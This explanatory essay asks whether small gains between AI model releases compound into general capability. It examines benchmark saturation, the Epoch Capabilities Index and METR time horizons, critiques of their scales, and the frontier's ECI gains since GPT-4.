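# Do small improvements from one AI model release to the next add up to general capability?

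## The dispute over small steps and what "compounding" can mean

Developers build a large language model by training a neural network on huge collections of text to predict how a passage continues. They then train it further to answer questions, write software or operate a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors bring out new models several times a year. Each model a company makes available is a release, and the frontier is the best capability any model offers on a given date. Most releases that advance the frontier advance it only a little.

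People who follow the field disagree about where a long run of small improvements leads. Some expect it to lead to general capability, or competence across most kinds of cognitive task, including unfamiliar ones, and then to transformative progress, which would change research or the economy as a whole. Others see the improvements as refinements that will level off.

The size of a step is its release increment, the measured difference between a new model and the best model before it. Different kinds of changes can produce the same increment. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) distinguishes letting the same trained model compute for longer, changing the trained model itself, and giving it access to products of earlier work such as notes or software libraries. Sunehag uses "grasp" for the performance a system can reach at each amount of work, and "grind" for success that takes a lot of work.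 A new model that scores 5 points higher only because it spends ten times as long on every question has moved the frontier, but through grind.

Developers and outside testers measure the improvement from one model to the next with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A benchmark is useful while it separates better models from worse ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. Its saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the statistical error of that gap. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a test of 10,000 questions. The paper's formula puts the error at about 4 points, which is larger than textbook statistics would give because the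 formula deliberately makes the error shrink less as a test gets larger. The 2-point gap is smaller than this error, and the benchmark gets 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the paper classes as high saturation. Nearly half of the 60 widely used text benchmarks in the study were saturated, and saturation was more common among the older ones.

Akhtar and colleagues use a separate term, stagnation, for top models whose scores bunch together well below the ceiling. When a curve flattens near the ceiling, the test may just be unable to measure further improvement. If it flattens far below, the models themselves may have stopped improving at that kind of task, at least until developers find a new way to build them. The index alone can't show which has happened, because it uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling.

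MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, is an example of a saturated test. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several frontier models have scored above 90 on it, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 publish no MMLU score, though they may have other reasons for leaving it out. Because such exams saturate, researchers can't use a single one to track frontier models over many years. They have to combine different tests, and how they build a capability scale from those tests affects how large each step looks.

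### Two readings of the same record

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that transformative progress comes through steady gains. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), he described models advancing from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, then to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work, with programming further ahead. He said this was what he had expected, give or take a year or two. He gave a 90% chance that AI systems would become what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Part of his remaining doubt concerned tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He had made a related argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic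 CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). Amodei wrote that public opinion swings every few months between claims that AI has hit a wall and claims of a breakthrough, while its cognitive capability rises smoothly.

*How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* (2026) explains the same view from the engineering side. Developers work on many things at once, and most of the changes are too small to notice when they come. Over two years, the changes included reasoning before an answer, web search, much longer inputs and better surrounding software. Users could not see others, such as faster chips, cleaner training data, and designs that run only a fraction of a giant model for each piece of text.

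Thane Ruthenis set out the opposite reading in *A Bear Case*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2025. Ruthenis expected progress to continue, but along dimensions that diverge from "getting generally smarter". He predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. He also expected reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts, to produce tools that would work reliably on fixed kinds of task but fail on others. These predictions rest on the view that models can solve scattered individual problems, along with a small range of problems similar to each. More training would then add to the problems they can solve but leave most of the gaps between them unfilled. *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* gives a compatible history, in which companies found after GPT-4 that larger models brought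 diminishing returns. They turned to refining already trained models for specific types of task, and the gains became narrower.

Ruthenis wrote that the rest of his predictions might no longer hold in one case, if AI systems solved mathematics. According to Sunehag, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that roughly 10,000 agents, working for 88 hours, had produced a proof that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a smooth outside force, can develop a singularity in finite time. This is one theorem, not all of mathematics, but it is a step toward the exception Ruthenis described.

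Neither side claims that progress has stopped. In a September 2025 comment on Zvi's post *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis called the rapid progress "indisputable". He gave about a 20% probability to a group of scenarios in which language models become transformative or catastrophic. He was also surer than ever that they would not scale to artificial general intelligence, which Sunehag defines as the ability to perform all economically valuable human cognitive work. A small improvement over the previous release fits either view, which is how many journalists could conclude from GPT-5 that progress had stalled while *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* rejected that conclusion.

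### What "5% better per release" can mean

If each release brings a 5% improvement, the total improvement after 20 releases depends on what the 5% is a percentage of. If every release adds 5% of the starting level, capability doubles. If every release is 5% better than the one before it, the gains multiply, and capability reaches 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, times its starting level. The 5% may also refer to errors. If a model gets 40% of its answers wrong and each successor removes 5% of the remaining errors, the error rate after 20 releases is 40% × 0.95²⁰, or about 14%.

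| Releases | Level, adding 5% of the start each time | Level, multiplying by 1.05 each time | Error rate, removing 5% of remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 31% |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.63 | 24% |
| 20 | 2.00 | 2.65 | 14% |

After five releases, adding and multiplying give results only about 2% apart, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. By the twentieth release, the steps differ much more. If gains add, that release contributes as much as the first, but if they multiply, it contributes 12.6% of the starting level, two and a half times the first step. When the percentage applies to errors, the steps shrink, from 2 percentage points removed by the first release to about three quarters of a point by the twentieth.

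On a benchmark that counts correct answers, only removing a share of the remaining errors each time can continue through all 20 releases. From a start of 60% correct, adding 3 points per release (5% of the starting score) would push the score past 100% at the fourteenth release, and multiplying by 1.05 would do so at the eleventh. Gains have to shrink near the top of such a test because scores cannot exceed 100%, so shrinking gains alone are not evidence that capability growth is slowing.

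A release is also a poor unit of progress. *The Release Clock*, a newsletter piece, assumes that the industry reaches daily releases around 2029 and calculates how gains would compound, first without a limit and then with a ceiling on capability. But a company that releases daily may just be dividing each advance into smaller steps. Twenty releases with gains of 0.5% each compound to only 10.5%. To interpret a percentage gain per release, readers also need to know how many releases there are in a year and whether the steps change in size as releases become more frequent.

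### Four senses of compounding

Compounding, broadly, is growth in which earlier gains increase later gains or their effects. Writers on AI use the word for at least four different processes, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Accumulation is the most modest sense of "compounding". New models keep the abilities of old ones and add something, so the total grows with the number of steps. Later steps can depend on earlier ones, but they need not be bigger, as they would be with compound interest. Sunehag calls this "cumulative deepening". Each stage inherits products of the stages before it, which keeps achievements within reach that would be increasingly hard to reach from the original starting point. One of Sunehag's examples is a machine that must report whether a growing string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. If it starts afresh every time, it has to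 read the whole string. If it keeps its previous answer and its place in the string, it needs only the newest digit and two operations, however long the string has become. Over the first 100 strings, that makes 200 operations instead of 5,150. Inheritance reduces the work needed to reach a distant result, but the machine doesn't get any faster at the next step.

If improvements accumulated at a steady pace, scores on a scale with equal units would rise in a straight line, by the same amount with each release. Testers would also have to find that new models keep the old abilities, since a release that gains in one area and loses in another has not accumulated anything.

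Most people use "compound interest" to mean growth at a constant percentage rate. Five per cent of a larger quantity is a larger step, so the curve bends upward on an ordinary chart. It is straight on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. The doubling time stays fixed, at just over 14 releases if each adds 5%. The claim that capability compounds in this sense requires a scale with a true zero, because percentages are meaningless when the zero point is arbitrary. For example, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The curve would look the same whether capability grew by a steady percentage because good models help to build better ones or because companies keep multiplying what they spend.

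Amplification concerns how a gain affects long tasks. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the whole task, its chance of completing *t* steps is *p*ᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that people usually take this as bad news, since errors pile up over a long task. The same formula also means that a small gain in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. If a model starts with 99% step accuracy and 20 releases again each remove 5% of the remaining errors, its step accuracy rises by less than two thirds of a point, to 99.64%. The length of task it completes half the time rises from about 69 steps to about 193.

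That calculation assumes equally hard steps, independent errors and a model that never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions for illustration and do not expect real models to satisfy them. Evidence of amplification would be single-step accuracy rising by smaller and smaller amounts while the length of chain that models complete on matched tasks keeps growing. Amplification can make models increasingly useful even as the gains in single-step accuracy shrink, but it does not produce those gains, and it does not make the next release better or bring it sooner.

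Feedback would provide that supply. More capable models would speed up further improvement, for instance by writing code and preparing training tasks for their successors. Sunehag sets a demanding condition for such feedback, called "positive recursive gain". A system must help produce its successor, and the successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement, in this usage, requires such gains to continue from one generation to the next. Making a fixed level of performance cheaper to reach is not enough, because a laboratory that can rebuild last year's model at half the cost may still find the next advance as hard as ever.

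A rising growth rate, with each doubling taking less time than the last, is a natural sign of feedback but doesn't prove it. Sunehag points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even while comparable improvements take more and more total work, because more people and machines join in and share their results. A steady curve doesn't rule out feedback either, because help from better models may be just large enough to cancel the growing difficulty of each advance. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know the inputs to each improvement as well as its size, and to count human effort separately from machine computation. AI agents can reduce the hours that people spend on an improvement while the computation behind it grows, and if people's time was the bottleneck, the next model still arrives sooner.

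A short series of releases can also look like any of these processes even if the pattern doesn't last. Sunehag describes S-shaped progress, in which a new method develops slowly, then improves fast as its use expands, and finally yields little as its opportunities run out, until another method starts a new climb. Such a curve resembles growth at a constant percentage rate near its beginning and is almost straight near its middle.

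### The argument in five premises

The case that small release increments lead to transformative progress can be written as five premises, each open to a different objection.

1. *The increments are real and of stable size.* A model that scores higher is more capable, and a step today is about as large as a step two years ago. The main objection is that developers optimise for benchmarks and testers choose benchmarks to suit current models, so scores can rise evenly without an even rise in capability.

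2. *The increments will continue.* Against this, sceptics argue that each new step costs more computation, data and money than the last, and that companies cannot go on increasing all of these at the present pace.

3. *The increments compound in at least one sense.* A critic can reply that plain accumulation may be too slow to transform anything, while the faster processes depend on conditions that may not hold.

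4. *The gains are shared across kinds of task.* The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, objects that developers improve models by a piecemeal process, which leaves them less general than enthusiasts suppose.

5. *The resulting capability changes real work.* The objection here is that jobs contain much that no test covers and organisations change slowly, so capability could rise for years with little effect on what an economy produces.

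The argument depends more on compounding when the time allowed is shorter. If improvements of stable size continued for decades and extended to every kind of task, accumulation alone could be enough. Transformation within a few years would require faster gains, or frontier models that are already close to the level that matters. Ruthenis grants that models will keep improving and disagrees with the optimists mainly over whether the gains are shared. *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* places the problem earlier, in the returns to scale themselves. Amodei treats the effect on real work as a separate process. He told Patel that the models' capability follows one fast exponential and their spread through the economy follows another, downstream of the first. He expects that spread to be faster than the adoption of any earlier technology but still to take time.

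## What a point of improvement measures

The premise that improvements between releases are stable in size assumes that their size is measurable. Benchmarks give each model a score, but the difference between two scores may not show how much more capable the newer model is. That depends on the kind of scale the scores form.

### Order, distance and ratio

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race show who beat whom, but not whether the gap was a tenth of a second or a minute. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, one unit means the same amount everywhere, so people can compare differences. A ratio scale, such as weight or duration, also has a true zero, which percentages and multiples require.

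Most claims about the pace of AI require more than a ranking of models, because they compare the sizes of improvements. Calling a release a small step means that it improved on the previous one by less than other releases did. "Progress is accelerating" means that this year's improvement is larger than last year's. Both claims require at least an interval scale. So does "exponential", because each difference on an exponential curve is larger than the previous one by the same factor.

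Suppose four successive models get capability values of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Squaring the values gives 1, 4, 9 and 16. Both series rank the models in the same order, but the first shows steady progress and the second shows acceleration. If all we know is the order, we have no reason to prefer either series.

A benchmark score is on a ratio scale when it counts correct answers, since 40 correct answers are twice as many as 20. But it may be only an ordinal measure of the ability behind those answers, which means it can rank models without showing how far apart they are. Two increases of the same size on the same test illustrate the problem. The odds in the last row are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

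| | From 80% to 84% | From 95% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 4 | 4 |
| Relative rise in the score | 5% | 4.2% |
| Fall in the number of errors | 20% | 80% |
| Odds of a right answer | from 4 to 5.25 | from 19 to 99 |

All four rows correctly describe the same results. The two steps are equal in points, and the second is slightly smaller in relative terms. But the second step removes four times as large a share of the errors, and it multiplies the odds by 5.2, compared with 1.3 for the first. Someone who checks every answer gains about as much from either step, while someone who leaves a model to work unattended gains far more from the second, which cuts errors from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100.

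The mix of questions also makes a gain hard to interpret. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A new model that solves 60 more of them than its predecessor scores 20 points higher, whether it has become better at mathematics in general or has picked up one skill that those 60 problems share.

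### How the Epoch Capabilities Index turns scores into points

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Its core is one formula:

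score = σ(α(C − D))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08. It needs only about 13 more to do the same on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21.

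The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown at first, so the fit estimates them together from the scores. This is possible because some models have taken the same tests. In an invented example, model X scores 50% and model Y scores 73% on an easy test, which a third model, Z, did not take. On a hard test, X scores 5%, Y scores 27% and Z scores 73%.

Let the easy test have difficulty 0 and slope 1, which only fixes the units. X scored 50% on it, so X has a capability of 0. Y scored 73%, so Y has a capability of 1, because σ(1) is 0.73. On the hard test, X's 5% corresponds to −3 inside the logistic function and Y's 27% to −1. One unit of capability raises that value by 2, so the hard test has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 1.5. Z's 73% on the hard test corresponds to +1, which requires a capability of 2. The formula therefore predicts that Z would score 88% on the easy test.

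Real scores are noisier and never fit exactly. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, to estimate 253 unknown values, choosing those that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The current index uses a Bayesian version of the fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models.

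The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 scored about 2.65 on the paper's original scale. Because the zero is arbitrary, an ECI of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than 130. Each new result also changes the joint fit, so the measured gain from one old release to the next can shift slightly years later.

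Epoch AI also takes each model's best result across settings such as the amount of reasoning, so a model can gain ECI points by computing for longer on each question. In Sunehag's terms, this is progress through grind.

### Where the size of an ECI point comes from

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the ECI scale is linear, so that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That property comes from the logistic function. Solving the formula for capability gives

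C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds of a right answer, so on a given benchmark one ECI point always corresponds to the same change in the log odds. By this measure, the step from 95% to 99% is about six times as large as the step from 80% to 84%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, the first step would correspond to about 7.9 ECI points and the second to about 1.3.

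Those sizes depend on the choice of curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler one, in which the score rises in a straight line with capability between 0% and 100% and is flat beyond those limits. With that curve, the two steps are exactly equal. The logistic version explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight-line version 86.8%, and the two did about equally well in cross-validation, which tests a fit on results withheld from it. The overall fit therefore doesn't favour the logistic version, in which the higher step is six times as large as the lower one.

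Errors in a benchmark's problems matter most when scores are near the maximum. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the main part of the first FrontierMath, and it rescales those scores so that 57% counts as full marks. A raw score of 55% then becomes 96%. If the true error rate were 40%, the same raw score would become 92%, and on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, that difference would equal more than 4 ECI points.

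Large differences in ECI are more reliable than small ones, so the rise from GPT-4 to the present frontier is a firmer finding than a 3-point gain by the latest model. In *General capability*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that criticises all such measures, Gregory Lewis (2026) replaced each model's ECI with its rank among the models. The ranks and the scores correlated at about 0.97, and their charts looked much alike. Lewis concludes that a different link function could change the gap between two neighbouring releases but would still show the broad rise over several years.

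### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks the model can complete. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the method in detail.

METR starts with about 230 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and more than 20 hours. METR times people on many of these tasks and measures each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average suited to quantities that differ by multiples (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length. The model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

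The next step is to fit a curve through the model's success rates:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and METR fits *h* and β to the results. The formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with log *h* in place of capability and log *t* in place of difficulty. But METR bases difficulty on human working time, while Epoch AI estimates it from the models' scores. The slope β also varies by model in METR's formula, instead of by benchmark as in the ECI.

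When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and β is 1, its 80% horizon is 2 hours. If β is 0.5, so that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, the 80% horizon is only 30 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have 80% horizons that differ by a factor of four.

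METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the method's main developers, explains that a horizon of 8 hours means the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person 8 hours. The model usually finishes much sooner than the person would, but people often misread the result as meaning that it can work alone for 8 hours.

### Objections to the tasks and the human times

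In *Against the METR graph*, the best-known attack on the method, Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks are unrealistic and the human completion times unsound. A computer can score every task, which rules out most work that calls for judgement. No task involves other AI agents, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment rarely changes while the model works. METR itself had listed these differences from real work and rated its tasks for "messiness". Witkin points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result.

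Witkin's other objections concern the people who attempted the tasks. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional network, and the original horizon estimates used 286 successful attempts on 97 of the longer tasks, about three per task. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, which Witkin argues rewards slow work, though it also gave bonuses for quick success.

If the human times are all too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the number of doublings between two models stays the same. Slow workers and a narrow sample therefore cast more doubt on statements such as "models can now do a day's work" than on the trend. They would distort the trend only if the bias grew or shrank with the length of the task. That could happen, since people may lose a larger share of their time on a ten-hour task than on a ten-minute one, and the longest tasks have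 the least evidence.

Witkin also objects that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the longer tasks, had public solutions that models may have seen in training. He was writing about the original suite of 170 tasks. The current version, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, keeps the method and adds more tasks. About 15% of these are public, and when METR recalculated without them, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%.

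Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was the exception, with its horizon falling from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced nearly all of the difference to a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did extremely well, and Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

Such a change matters a great deal when measuring a single release. Lewis gives the 50% horizon of the preceding model, Claude Opus 4.5, as 293 minutes. With all tasks included, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 1.3 doublings longer. Without the public tasks, the gain shrinks to roughly 0.6 doublings, assuming the older model's figure hardly changes, so a few tasks account for about half of the gain.

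METR's own list of uncertainties is long:

- *The choice of tasks.* METR considers this the largest source of uncertainty. The confidence intervals often reach a factor of 2 in both directions.
- *The shape of the curve.* Reasonable alternatives lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.
- *Errors in the human times.* Four in five timed attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of the true length, by METR's estimate, and four in five researcher estimates within a factor of 4. Correcting for this might lower frontier 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

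A model could even get better at short tasks and receive a lower horizon as a result. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The original curve had to be shallow to allow for a few failures on easy tasks. Without those failures, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Long tasks are also scarce. METR has none above 30 hours, so the best models fail few tasks, and the fit for those models depends more on its assumptions. Tasks were already scarce in 2025, when the frontier advanced through the range of one to four hours. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks of that length in METR's published data. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* expects the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially with their length, and adds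 that most tasks of 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained, which makes them less valid tests.

### A straight line and an exponential from the same progress

A chart of the best ECI over time looks close to a straight line, while a chart of METR's horizons curves steeply upward. The two charts can show the same progress, because the ECI rises roughly in step with the logarithm of the horizon. People nonetheless cite the first as evidence of steady progress and the second as evidence of an explosion.

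To test the link, Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known horizons to fit a straight line between capability and log horizon, then checked it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation. On their original scale, where the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, it implies that horizons grow 7.6-fold annually.

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reports a rule of thumb from other observers that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch AI gives the same figure as of the index's launch but doesn't state a success rate. By this rule, a 15-point rise in the ECI over a year would mean three doublings, or an eightfold increase in the horizon. The table below starts from a hypothetical model with an ECI of 150 and an 80% horizon of one hour.

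| Year | ECI | ECI points gained | 80% horizon | Hours gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | – | 1 hour | – |
| 1 | 165 | 15 | 8 hours | 7 |
| 2 | 180 | 15 | 64 hours | 56 |
| 3 | 195 | 15 | 512 hours | 448 |

For the same models, the ECI rises in equal steps while the hours grow faster and faster. The rule has limits. The last two rows lie well beyond METR's longest tasks, and Naam mentions the rule to dispute what people infer from it about real work. The link is also no longer a fully independent check, because Epoch AI now includes METR's horizons among the benchmarks it uses to calculate the ECI. Ho and colleagues did not include them among their benchmarks, so the original correlation doesn't have this problem.

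Lewis finds the same two patterns in METR's own data. The share of tasks that models complete again appears to rise in straight lines, with a steeper one from about 2024, and each extra 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. This happens because each doubling of task length takes in a roughly similar share of METR's tasks.

He also doubts that hours are a good unit of ability. He suggests that the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially as the task gets harder for them. METR found that its own engineers did certain tasks from their daily work about ten times as fast as outside engineers did, but few people would call them ten times as capable. On this view, a task's length depends on who is doing it, and steady growth in ability would produce exponential growth in horizons.

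Lewis also points out that if hours are the right unit, the update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 added 426. On the 80% horizon, the update would still be 40% as large as all earlier progress. That is hard to believe of capability, though it might be true of something narrower, such as the amount of paid work a model could take over. Employers pay by the hour, so a model that completes tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much to them.

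### Whether capability has a vertical axis at all

Lewis argues more broadly that no chart of AI capability has a good vertical axis. Any measurement of capability relies on two inferences, one from the score to the skill tested and another from that skill to general capability. Loose connections are enough to preserve the order of the results. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics. But the connections must be almost exact to preserve the size of the differences, and nobody would conclude from those marks that the first pupil is 50% better.

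Better statistics can fix only the first jump. If every benchmark had the same slope, a version of the ECI could have an interval scale, on which one unit changed the odds of a right answer by the same factor everywhere. But it would still measure only how well models answer benchmark questions. Even if a higher score always meant greater wider capability, equal gains in score could correspond to unequal gains in that capability.

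He adds that benchmarks change along with the models, because designers choose tasks that separate the models available at the time. From 2024 they produced many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, just as developers were releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. The ECI began to rise faster in the same year, and he suspects that part of the apparent acceleration arose because the index had shifted towards measuring what the new models do well.

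The slope in Epoch AI's formula is meant to correct for such differences between tests, but it works only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, shifted or stretched. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all fit that curve. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, the data determine only the order of the models.

METR's suite also joins two sets of tasks, very short software actions and the longer HCAST tasks. Lewis observes that the models' progress speeds up at about the point where they move from the first set to the second. If he is right, the ECI and the time horizon don't independently confirm the acceleration of 2024, since the same kind of distortion could have produced it in both.

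As a check, Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times on random selections of the benchmarks. The yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases, close to the original 0.55. They also compared benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with benchmarks the companies ignore. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the published ones, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

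These results count against the suspicion that a few favoured tests create the trend. They are weaker evidence against Lewis's account, because a bias that most benchmarks share would remain in any random selection of them. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes the same point when it warns that 20 benchmarks with one trend may provide only about three independent pieces of evidence. A more direct test would rate each model only on benchmarks released before it, but those are the most likely to be saturated, so there would be little data at the frontier. Lewis presents his account of 2024 only as a possibility that fits the data.

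So the argument is strong against exact claims, such as that one release was a 20% bigger advance than another or that capability grows along a particular curve, but weaker against rough comparisons. Lewis grants that people can sometimes rank differences without a proper unit. For example, people can tell without a democracy scale that the United States and North Korea differ much more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. Similarly, GPT-4 is clearly further from the current frontier than the last two releases are from each other.

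We can learn a good deal from scores even if a point doesn't represent the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Stretching parts of the scale doesn't change the order of the models, and the order is enough to establish that the frontier has moved.

The ECI also remains useful for prediction as long as its relation to horizons holds for the next models, whatever an ECI point measures. In predicting the horizons of models left out of the fit, it explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Forecasters who extend a trend line have to choose an axis, because a straight line on a logarithmic chart gives a much longer future horizon than one on an ordinary chart, even with the same data. They can check which choice was better once later models are released.

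Practical thresholds are the most useful measure for deciding whether small steps add up. For example, we can test whether a model completes four out of five eight-hour programming tasks for less than an engineer's wage, without needing a unit of general capability. Both posts recommend concrete questions of this kind over a single number. They disagree about METR's horizons, which *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* accepts as a comparatively natural measure and Lewis does not.

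"Transformative" describes a threshold, such as a model being able to do a whole job. A series of releases may reach that threshold even if nobody can compare the sizes of the improvements. The case for transformative progress could therefore succeed even if the premise of equal steps turned out to have no clear meaning. But without a scale for measuring improvements, no one can calculate from past ones how many more releases it would take.

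## What the releases since GPT-4 add up to

The size of any single ECI step is uncertain, but the index covers the leading models since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, which is long enough to show how small steps add up. In July 2026, Epoch AI published an analysis of which models had held the highest score and for how long. The table below uses scores from that analysis to list every model that beat all earlier ones. Where two models came out on the same day, the lower-scoring one is listed first. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

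| Release date | Model | ECI | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.82 | – |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.86 | 1.04 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.57 | 0.71 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.78 | 1.21 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 | 1.22 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | 135.85 | 5.85 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.56 | 0.71 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.74 | 6.18 |
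| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.92 | 2.18 |
| 16 April 2025 | o4-mini | 146.53 | 1.61 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.10 | 0.57 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 148.04 | 0.94 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 1.96 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.48 | 0.48 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.43 | 2.95 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 153.75 | 0.32 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.72 | 0.97 |
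| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.55 | 0.83 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.85 | 0.30 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 156.22 | 0.37 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.91 | 1.69 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 158.63 | 0.72 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.29 | 2.66 |

The 22 steps after GPT-4 add up to 35.5 points. The mean step is 1.6 points and the median is about 1.0. The steps to o1-preview and o1, OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering, were much larger than the rest. Together they added 12 points, about a third of the total. OpenAI made 17 of the 22 record-setting models, Anthropic three and Google two.

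No single step is large compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a confidence interval from 158.4 to 170.3, and at each of the 22 steps the new leader's interval overlaps with the old leader's. Some of the smallest steps may be noise, although overlap doesn't prove that two models are equally capable. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader and notes that several leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

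The total gain is much more certain than the gain from any single release. If the score for a model in between is too high, the step up to it looks too large and the next step looks too small by the same amount. These errors cancel when the steps are added, so the total depends only on the first and last scores. The bottom of GPT-5.5 Pro's interval is still 25 points above the top of GPT-4's.

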